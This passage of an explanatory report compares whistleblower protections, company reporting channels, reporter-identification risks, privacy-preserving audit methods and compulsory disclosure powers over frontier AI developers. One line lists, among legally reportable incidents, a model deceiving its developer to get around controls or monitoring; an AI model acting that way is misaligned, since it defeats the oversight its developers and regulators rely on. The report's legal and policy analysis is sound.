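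An engineer doing the same job in Dublin could report the skipped test to the AI Office as a suspected breach of the AI Act and rely on Ireland's version of the Directive for protection. An engineer in California could also use the AI Office's tool, but would probably have trouble using European employment law to challenge a dismissal in San Francisco. SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign authorities, so the engineer should tell California's Attorney General as well.

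| Law | Who can use it | Does it cover danger without law-breaking? | Who can receive the report | What the employee must prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if catastrophic | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Report contributed to retaliation | Temporary court orders, legal fees |
| California's general law | All employees | No | Government agencies, managers | Report contributed; presumed within 90 days | Reinstatement, lost pay, civil penalty |
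| New York's general law | Current and former employees, many contractors | Yes | Managers; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Retaliation was because of the report | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Report contributed to retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
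| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; press in some cases | Made a report and suffered a disadvantage | Compensation, which varies by country |
| UK law | Workers, including agency workers | Yes | Employer, listed officials, members of Parliament; press in some cases | Report was the main reason for dismissal | Uncapped compensation, pay until the case ends |

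## Can an employee report without being identified?

Laws against retaliation mostly help employees after a company has punished them. Many employees would rather the company never learn who reported. California now requires large developers to let some staff report anonymously inside the company. But hiding a name may not be enough, because the company can check who could have known the information in the report.

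### The anonymous channel in SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that other employees can most likely use the channel too, at least to report violations of the law.

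According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, the developer must then tell the reporter every month how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must also give a summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

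The monthly updates should reassure employees who doubt that anyone will act, and the quarterly summaries make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. But an anonymous reporter can receive updates only through a two-way messaging system, such as a website where they log in with a code. Each login from a work laptop may leave a trace.

An employee who is identified after using the channel may have less protection than they expect. The Institute for Law & AI points out that good faith is enough to use the channel, but SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Suppose a researcher sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result and reports it anonymously. If a manager recognises the writing style and demotes the researcher, the researcher has no claim under that part of the law, even though they used the channel properly. Anonymity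 can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company can say it never knew who wrote the report.

### What the companies have published

In July 2025, AIWI launched the "Publish Your Policies" campaign with support from more than 30 organisations and experts. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), OpenAI was then the only frontier company with a public whistleblowing policy. The campaign also asked companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and how many reporters complain of retaliation. AIWI found that no major AI company published this information. Transformer reported that one company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

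Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and OpenAI expanded its own in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one by late January.

| Company | Public policy in late January 2026 | Anonymous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full whistleblowing policy | Yes |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework only | Yes |
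| xAI | None | No, according to its own survey answers in summer 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None | No public policy to check |
| Meta | None | No public policy to check |

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. Staff and contractors can report anonymously, orally or in writing, through an "Integrity Line" that the compliance team manages. OpenAI (2026) says it cannot access metadata that would identify them, and that it sends any follow-up questions through the same line. The policy also says staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company, and names the California Attorney General's hotline.

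An engineer reporting a skipped test at OpenAI would have to choose between two categories. The company's policy treats a failure to follow its safety framework as an "AI safety concern", but an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as "misconduct". If the engineer reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, give an update within 30 days and find out whether anyone broke a rule. If the engineer raises a safety concern, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises only to tell the reporter when the review ends. An engineer with good reason to think someone skipped the test deliberately should probably report it as misconduct.

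AIWI judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them, so it's unclear how much the campaign contributed. The policy does not mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly summaries, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. OpenAI promises to get the reporter's consent before sharing their identity more widely, but only in the policy's appendix for the European Union.

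Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI. An engineer could use it to report that Anthropic had skipped a test promised in the framework, but not that the company had misled its investors. Reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it, which SB 53 does not require.

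Most of what outsiders know about xAI's whistleblowing system comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI and OpenAI answered its questions about whistleblowing in the summer of 2025. xAI said that its human resources department ran the system and needed management's approval to start an investigation. The company did not provide for anonymous reports and set no deadlines. Its policy explicitly covered misleading statements to regulators and the public, but not breaches of its public safety framework. OpenAI did not say that its own policy explicitly covered such misleading statements.

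OpenAI said its investigators could open a case without approval, even against senior managers, and hire outside experts. Both companies' accounts are self-reported, and in January 2026 AIWI still could not tell how independent OpenAI's compliance team was. The survey also predates SB 53, which now requires xAI to offer an anonymous channel if it and its affiliates earn enough to count as a large developer.

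Before Anthropic published its policy, it answered a later survey by the Future of Life Institute. Its answers covered who could use the policy, how the system protected confidentiality and how the policy protected people who reported to outsiders (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Google DeepMind and Meta may have equally good systems, but a job applicant comparing the companies could not tell whether they do.

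Reporting internally may be risky even through a good channel. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees raise a problem with their employer first, so this figure does not show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones. But an internal report does alert the company to a critic. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, which seems sensible for an employee with half their pay in equity.

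### How a company works out who reported

Suppose ten people know about the skipped test and the company learns that one of them reported it. If it knows nothing else, each has a 10% chance of being the reporter. If the report quotes a results page that only three of them opened, the chance rises to 33% for each of those three. The company could identify the three from its access logs, without any access to the reporting system.

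The company may also remember who complained. If the engineer objected to a manager last month, the company might consider the engineer five times as likely to have reported as each of the other nine. The engineer would then have a five in fourteen chance, or 36%, of being the reporter. A manager who wants to withhold a promotion can act on that suspicion, even though it falls well short of proof.

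OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to automate part of the search for leakers. In February 2026, The Information reported that when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, OpenAI's security team feeds the text into the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The tool identifies files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it's unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. The Decoder's article includes no response from OpenAI.

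A company has a legitimate reason to look for people who leak trade secrets to the press. But the same search could identify an employee who reported to a regulator, if a letter from the regulator repeated details from the report. OpenAI's promise about metadata would not prevent this, because the search uses the content of the report and the company's own records.

Trying to stay anonymous can also break company rules. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media and the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. An employee who discusses a concern with a colleague on a private messaging app might therefore give the company a reason for dismissal unrelated to the concern. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had used Signal, although the company's stated reasons were broader.

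Employees who report can make themselves harder to identify by describing facts that many colleagues know and by not quoting a document that few have opened. But the details that few people know are often the ones an investigator most needs.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that a confidential report can still expose its author if an inspection follows soon afterwards. The employee has no control over when the authority inspects. If the company knows that the authority inspects only after a report, and only a few people knew about the problem, the inspection leaves it with a short list of suspects.

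### Hiding a true answer among random ones

In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people embarrassing questions without learning any one person's true answer. In a common version of this method, called randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A yes doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes, because it may have come from the second toss.

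Suppose an authority asks all 200 employees of a company whether they know of a safety violation, and ten of them do. Each of the ten has a 75% chance of saying yes, 50% from answering truthfully and 25% from the second coin. Each of the other 190 has a 25% chance of saying yes. The authority should expect 7.5 + 47.5 = 55 people to say yes.

If nobody knew of a violation, the authority would expect 50 yeses. But the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. The five extra yeses are within one standard deviation. If the authority investigated every company with at least 55 yeses, it would investigate about 53% of companies like this one and 23% of companies where nobody knew of a violation.

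The employees are well protected, since only 7.5 of the 55 people who say yes, or about 14%, are likely to know of a violation. The authority could get a clearer signal by asking people to answer truthfully more often, but a yes would then be harder to deny.

| Chance of having to answer truthfully | Expected yeses if ten people know | Expected yeses if nobody knows | Standard deviation | Chance that someone who says yes knows |
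|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 6.1 | 14% |
| 75% | 32.5 | 25 | 4.7 | 27% |
| 90% | 19 | 10 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Randomised response works much better when many people know about the violation. If 100 of the 200 knew, the authority would expect 100 yeses instead of 50, a difference that chance could hardly explain. But when that many people know, any of them can already report fairly safely, because the company would have so many suspects. People most need anonymity when only a few of them know, and that is when the method gives the weakest signal.

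Repeating the survey every month would gradually give the authority a clearer total, but anyone who saw the answers could also pick out the employees who said yes in ten months out of twelve. The survey also produces only a number, so an investigator who learns that someone probably knows something still has to find out what it is, such as which test the company skipped.

### Inspecting at random

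An authority can also randomise its own behaviour. According to Richter and Kusner, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) adapted randomised response to whistleblowing. Richter and Kusner analyse a version in which the authority sometimes ignores its reports and picks a company to inspect at random, so it sometimes inspects a company that nobody reported and sometimes leaves a reported company uninspected.

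Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its employees has reported it. If the authority inspects only after reports, an inspection makes the company certain. If the authority inspects 80% of the companies with a report and 20% of those without one, the probability that someone reported this company, given an inspection, is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

If ten people could have made the report and the company has no reason to suspect one more than another, each has a 10% chance of being the reporter.

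Most of this protection comes from inspecting companies that nobody has reported. If the authority acted on every report and still inspected 20% of the other companies, the 31% would rise only to 36%. But leaving some reports without an inspection also prevents a manager who has threatened the staff from learning that the threat worked. If the authority always acted on reports, a year without inspections would prove that nobody had reported.

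Holding back also means ignoring some true reports, which makes reporting less worthwhile for an employee who wants the problem fixed. With a 60% chance of losing a year's pay and a 50% chance that someone acts, reporting is worthwhile only if the engineer values action at $668,000 or more. If randomising halved the chance of retaliation to 30% and cut the chance of action to 40%, that threshold would fall to $418,000. In this simple calculation, randomising encourages reports whenever it reduces the chance of retaliation proportionally more than the chance of action.

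An authority would find it hard to justify ignoring a credible report that a model could help someone make a virus. It could reasonably act on every report that serious and carry out extra random inspections to protect the employees who reported.

### What Richter and Kusner can guarantee

Richter and Kusner wanted to set an exact limit on how much a company could learn from a series of audits. In their model, an authority receives reports about several companies and chooses one company to audit at each step. The authority keeps the reports secret, but every company sees which companies the authority audits. They make the worst-case assumption that the company under suspicion knows how the authority chooses and knows about every report except the one it is trying to detect.

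Their standard comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that limits what a published result reveals about any single record. For any set A of possible audit sequences, they require that

probability of A with the report ≤ probability of A without it + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller δ means better protection. They prove that seeing the audits can then raise the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed the report by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.10 and the company starts out thinking that a report is as likely as not, it will guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

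The limit applies to each report separately, so it weakens when one person files several. Someone who files three could raise the company's chance of guessing correctly to 65%.

The guarantee concerns how often the company guesses correctly whether someone reported, but an employee may worry more about being suspected. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a report, and a report would raise the chance of an audit from 5% to 15%. A δ of 0.10 allows this. After an audit, the chance that someone reported is 25%. The company's best guess is still that nobody did, so its guesses are no more accurate than before. But a manager who would punish someone on a 25% suspicion now has a reason to act. Under this method, a single report would usually change the chance of an audit by less than in this example, but the guarantee alone does not rule out a change this large.

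Richter and Kusner prove that simply mixing in random choices, as in the previous example, cannot meet this standard and still be very useful. With five companies and a δ of 0.10, the authority would have to choose at random at least 87.5% of the time. It would audit the most-reported company at most 30% of the time, no matter how many reports it received, compared with 20% if it ignored the reports.

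They propose adding the randomness to the number of reports instead:

1. The authority counts the reports about each company since it last audited that company.
2. It adds a random number, positive or negative, to each count.
3. It audits the company with the highest result.
4. It resets that company's count to zero and starts again with new random numbers.

A company with many more reports than the others will usually still rank first, but a single report rarely changes the order. The method generates random numbers so as to add little extra noise over a long series of audits. At a δ of 0.10, planning for 1,000 audits instead of 100 increases the basic noise setting by only about 14%.

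The table shows what their formulas imply for an authority choosing between two companies it last audited 100 steps ago. A coin toss would pick the company with more reports 50% of the time.

| δ | Randomised response, any number of reports | Their method, one more report | Their method, ten more reports | Their method, 32 more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at most 55% | 51% | 64% | 87% |
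| 0.10 | at most 60% | 53% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.20 | at most 70% | 56% | 92% | over 99% |

Their method is much better than randomised response when there are many reports. But if only one engineer reports, that report barely affects which company the authority chooses, and randomised response may do slightly better. Even if all ten people who knew about the skipped test reported it, an authority using a δ of 0.10 would choose the wrong company about a quarter of the time.

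In simulations, Richter and Kusner's method did nearly as well as an authority that always audited the most-reported company, and far better than randomised response. The main simulation had 50 companies and 1,000 audits, with an average of about 11 new reports before each audit. Few AI regulators are likely to receive credible reports at that rate. The method might be more practical for a large agency that oversees many industries, or for a smaller one willing to accept weaker privacy.

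Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, and they warn that their guarantee does not cover access logs or other information the company may have. The guarantee also fails if the audit is too narrow. If inspectors ask only for the records of one missing test, they reveal what someone told them, even if they chose the company at random. It would be safer to ask for the records of every test the company had promised. If the authority audits only one or two developers a year, it will also have few routine audits among which to hide one prompted by a report.

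## What can authorities force AI companies and their staff to disclose?

An inspector needs a legal power to demand the records of every test a company promised to run. The EU has powers written specifically for AI, while US authorities mostly have to combine new state laws with older powers over consumer protection, securities fraud and crime. These powers range from requiring a company to fill in a form after an accident to jailing a person for refusing to answer a question.

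### Standing duties to report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That is the deadline in the enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, though an analysis by the California Assembly counted the 15 days from the incident itself. Because the period starts at discovery, a company that is slow to notice an incident can report it months after it happened without missing the deadline. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

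Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

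Even if a foreign spy copied the weights of the best model in the world, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading until somebody got hurt. A skipped safety test isn't an incident either. The company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model, and it may not make a materially false statement about following its own framework, but it has no duty to tell the state that it broke a promise.

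SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones. Outsiders can also struggle to tell which companies are covered, because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well have qualified, but outsiders couldn't show it.

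The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

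New York's second trigger may matter more than its shorter deadline. Suppose a company's staff have good evidence of an incident on day 3, but the company doesn't formally conclude that one happened until day 20. In New York, the report is due on day 6. In California, it is due on day 18 if a court decides that the company discovered the incident on day 3, but the company could argue that it discovered the incident on day 20 and had until day 35 to report it.

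New York is stricter in other ways too. Both states require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state's new AI office must agree to it. Large developers will pay for the office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership and contact details, though the requirement to file it resembles a licence.

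In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for AI companies' staff, lists them as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

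| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Must the developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, within 5 days |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

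The European reports must also be more detailed. A report on California's form includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Signatories of the European code must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list what they have done in response. They send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

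None of these duties requires anyone to check that a company reported everything it should have. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The legislature dropped this requirement, but Illinois has included audits in its rules for frontier developers. An auditor who compares the framework with the test records could find the skipped test without a tip from the engineer, if the company hands over complete records.

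There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that even under the order, a company that discovered a dangerous capability outside a formal test would not have had to tell the government.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Outsiders may then be able to compare what companies had to disclose with what their staff volunteered.

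### Orders addressed to a company

A standing duty covers only the events that a legislature thought of in advance. With an order, an authority can ask about something specific.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that a developer of a general-purpose model must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission could, for example, ask for a list of every safety test a company ran before a release, with dates and results, and check whether any test the company had promised was missing.

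If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The developer must provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include access to source code. An evaluation lets the AI Office run tests whose results are missing from the developer's documents.

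Article 101 lets the Commission enforce both powers with fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request, withholding access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $150 million, 150 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission could begin to enforce these rules in August 2026.

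A developer can reduce how often it has to answer such requests by signing the voluntary code of practice. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that declines to sign, as Meta has, may still have to provide much the same information under orders.

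In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most flexible powers to make companies disclose information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to file a special report answering written questions about its business. The FTC doesn't need to suspect the company of anything, so it can use these orders to study a whole industry. When the FTC investigates possible unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and oral testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

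The FTC handles consumer protection and competition, so it would need to connect a safety problem to one of these. A company that told customers it tested every model before release, but didn't, may have deceived them. The FTC would find it much harder to use a civil investigative demand against a company that made no promises and trained a dangerous model for its own use. It might still be able to require a special report from that company, since it can ask about a company's practices in general.

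State attorneys general have similar powers. SB 53 gives no power to demand documents, but California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas in investigations under other state law. Developers that black out parts of their published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years, so investigators should still be able to find them if they suspect that a company hid more than trade secrets.

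### What the UK can compel

The UK government has no general power to make an AI developer disclose how it tests its models or what those tests found. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. If Google DeepMind declined to share a test result about biological weapons, the institute could not order it to do so.

Other UK regulators have strong powers over narrower subjects. The Information Commissioner can demand information about how a company uses personal data, and an act passed in 2025 added a power to require people to attend interviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can question staff in competition investigations. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services and interview some of their employees under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom could therefore investigate a chatbot on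 a social media site, but would struggle to use that act to ask about an unreleased model.

Parliamentary committees can summon witnesses, but they rely heavily on embarrassment to make them attend. Parliament has not jailed or fined a reluctant witness in more than a century, and a committee cannot compel someone who stays abroad, so an executive in San Francisco could decline.

### Orders addressed to a person

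A company chooses who answers a request for information, and its lawyers usually draft the reply. An order to a named person avoids both problems. For example, an engineer who learned that a test was skipped would have to answer from their own knowledge, probably under oath.

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena documents or testimony on any subject Congress could legislate on, including AI safety. The committee needs no evidence of a crime. In many committees the chair can issue a subpoena without the minority's support, so the majority party largely controls the power. A witness who defies a subpoena can go to prison for up to a year, but only if the House or Senate refers the case and the Justice Department agrees to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, which may take months or years.

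Federal agencies can question individuals about matters within their authority. The SEC could subpoena an AI company's engineer in a fraud investigation, and the FTC could demand the engineer's oral testimony in a deception case. If the engineer ignored the demand, the agency would usually have to persuade a judge to enforce it, and disobeying the judge's order would be contempt of court.

In a criminal investigation, federal prosecutors can call a witness before a grand jury, a group of citizens that decides in secret whether to bring charges. The witness's lawyer has to wait outside the room. If the witness has no valid reason for refusing to testify, a judge can jail them until they agree to, for up to 18 months. Private lawsuits can also compel testimony. If investors sued an AI developer for misleading them about safety, their lawyers could eventually question its engineers under oath.

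The EU has nothing quite like this for AI. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act apply to the developer, and neither lets the Commission summon one of the developer's engineers. Even in competition cases, where the Commission's powers are older and stronger, it generally needs a person's consent for a formal interview, although its inspectors can ask staff for explanations during a raid. To hear from an engineer at an AI company, the Commission would probably have to rely on the engineer coming forward.

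### Who can refuse to answer?

In the US, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that might help convict them of a crime. It covers confessions and answers that would lead prosecutors to evidence. But it doesn't cover answers that would only get the witness fired, damage their reputation or make them lose a civil lawsuit.

Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who holds company records must hand them over in response to a valid subpoena, even if the records incriminate the employee personally.

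Most AI employees would probably have no grounds to refuse to answer, since few unsafe practices are crimes. Skipping a promised test exposes the company to a civil penalty under SB 53 but does not by itself expose the engineer to prosecution. The engineer could be prosecuted if they had falsified a test result that the company sent to a federal agency, or if they had copied confidential files to prove their case, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. An employee who gathered strong evidence by copying files might therefore have good reason to stay silent.

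Authorities can remove this reason for refusing to testify by granting use immunity. Congress created the current federal version in 1970, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The government can compel a witness to testify if prosecutors may not use the testimony or anything derived from it. Prosecutors can still charge the witness, but they must prove that all their evidence came from an independent source.

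Suppose the engineer testifies under immunity that copied files are on a laptop at home. Prosecutors who search the home because of that answer cannot use the laptop against the engineer. If they had already found the files through the company's access logs, they could use the logs. The immunity does not cover lies in the testimony, and it does not stop the employer from suing or firing the engineer.

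Granting a witness immunity can make it harder to prosecute them later. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his televised testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Congress has also made granting immunity harder than issuing a subpoena. A committee must approve it by a two-thirds vote of its members, give the Attorney General ten days' notice, and then obtain a court order. On a committee of 40, two-thirds is 27 votes, which usually requires some support from both parties.

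EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents, even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force it to admit one. The courts would probably apply the same principle to the AI Act. The Commission could then require a developer to say which tests it ran and when, and to hand over emails about the decision to release a model, but not to say whether the release breached its obligations. This protection is narrow, since a good investigator can usually prove the breach from the documents.

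People have a wider right to silence in the EU. Italy's financial regulator fined a man €50,000 for not answering its questions about suspected insider dealing. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that authorities may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish their own liability for a crime, or for an administrative offence with penalties severe enough to count as criminal. The person still can't refuse to turn up or use the right simply to delay. The ruling would protect few AI engineers, because fines under Article 101 of the AI Act fall on companies.

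### Do confidentiality agreements block an order?

A confidentiality agreement cannot override a legal duty to testify. If a court or committee orders an engineer to describe a skipped test, the company can't lawfully use the agreement to keep them quiet. Many agreements explicitly allow disclosures that the law requires.

Confidentiality agreements often require an employee to warn the company before answering a legal demand for information. This gives the company time to ask a judge to restrict the questions or seal the answers. Courts fairly often do so to protect trade secrets, but a trade secret seldom justifies withholding relevant evidence altogether. Conversations with the company's lawyers have much stronger protection, which the employee generally can't waive on the company's behalf.

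A subpoena from a congressional committee would settle whether the engineer could speak, but an invitation to an informal briefing might not. The confidentiality agreement may still apply at the briefing unless a whistleblower law overrides it. SB 53 protects covered employees' disclosures to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term, so a cautious lawyer might not assume that it includes a congressional committee.

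Being compelled to testify wouldn't necessarily protect an engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers employees who testify in a public body's investigation or hearing, but only about suspected legal violations. If a committee compelled an employee to describe a dangerous but lawful practice, the employee might have to rely on SB 53's narrower protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

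### Proposals for routine questioning

Authorities usually issue subpoenas after something has gone wrong. Some researchers would rather have officials talk to AI staff regularly, before anyone knows of a problem.

Wasil and colleagues propose that a US agency interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. Officials would ask about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the company's safety plans and culture. They cite similar interviews in nuclear security and aviation. A small team could manage the 50 interviews a month needed to cover ten researchers at each of five companies. Finding interviewers who know enough to recognise an alarming answer would be harder.

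Wasil and colleagues suggest having the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency conduct these interviews. Under current law, neither has a general power to make AI researchers answer questions, so the interviews would have to be voluntary unless Congress created such a power. A company that agreed to the interviews might still tell its staff to attend, leaving researchers with little real choice.

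Their proposal for embedded auditors would probably have to be compulsory, at least for the company. The auditors would attend meetings, see security-relevant information and regularly interview staff, much like the resident inspectors who have worked at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A nuclear operator has to admit inspectors to keep its licence, but AI developers have no comparable licence. Unless a law gave auditors a right to stay, a developer that disliked their questions could ask them to leave.

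Scher proposes that, under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, inspectors interview researchers to find out whether anyone is continuing banned work. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier of AI, few enough that inspectors could realistically interview many of them. A researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse.

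His precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The inspected country's representatives attend the interview and can object to questions they consider irrelevant, but the country must supply the information the inspection requires. These obligations bind governments, so whether a chemist can be punished for staying silent depends on the country's own law. An AI agreement on this model would therefore compel governments and companies to make researchers available, but leave open whether the researchers had to answer.

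Scher also suggests requiring companies to periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no banned research is happening. This would be cheap, and a false statement could carry criminal penalties, as it does for chief executives who certify false financial accounts. But he thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and a company that chose the signatories could easily pick people who knew nothing.

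In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list interviews as one of six "layers" of verification, alongside whistleblower programmes, intelligence gathering and technical monitoring of AI chips. They like that interviews are simple and have been used before. Their main doubt is whether people hiding a violation could lie undetected.

Interviews are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of revealing it in an interview, through honesty or a slip. If five people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If 20 know, it is 64%. These figures assume that the interviews are independent, and they would be considerably lower if the company coached everyone to tell the same story. Inspectors could respond by requesting records and comparing them with what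 people said. Scher also suggests polygraphs as a screen, though he acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, so that one could catch what another missed. But two of the layers, interviews and whistleblower programmes, depend on the same employees. If regular questioning made them more or less willing to come forward on their own, adding interviews would change how well whistleblower programmes worked.

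## Why might compulsion reduce voluntary reports, and why might it increase them?

Compulsion could change what both AI employees and their employers volunteer. A company deciding whether to admit a violation mostly compares the financial cost of admitting it with that of staying silent. An employee usually hasn't committed the violation, and weighs the chance of getting it fixed against the possible loss of a job, equity and friends. Compulsion could therefore make companies more forthcoming and their employees more cautious.

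### When a company reports itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the standard rule. A company that has broken the law reports itself if

r ≤ p × s

where r is the cost of confessing, p is the chance that the authority will find out anyway, and s is the full penalty if it does.

Suppose the full penalty is $10 million and confessing costs $2 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, silence costs $1 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. Confessing becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds 20%, so at 30%, when silence costs $3 million on average, the company confesses.

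Inspections, subpoenas and interviews raise the chance of detection, so compulsion should usually make companies report themselves more often. Self-reporting also saves the authority work. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, 20 of which have broken a rule, and it inspects 30% of those that haven't confessed. It has to inspect 30 companies if nobody confesses, but only 24 of the remaining 80 if all 20 violators do. This needn't make breaking the rule more attractive, because the authority can charge violators who confess just under the $3 million they would otherwise expect to pay.

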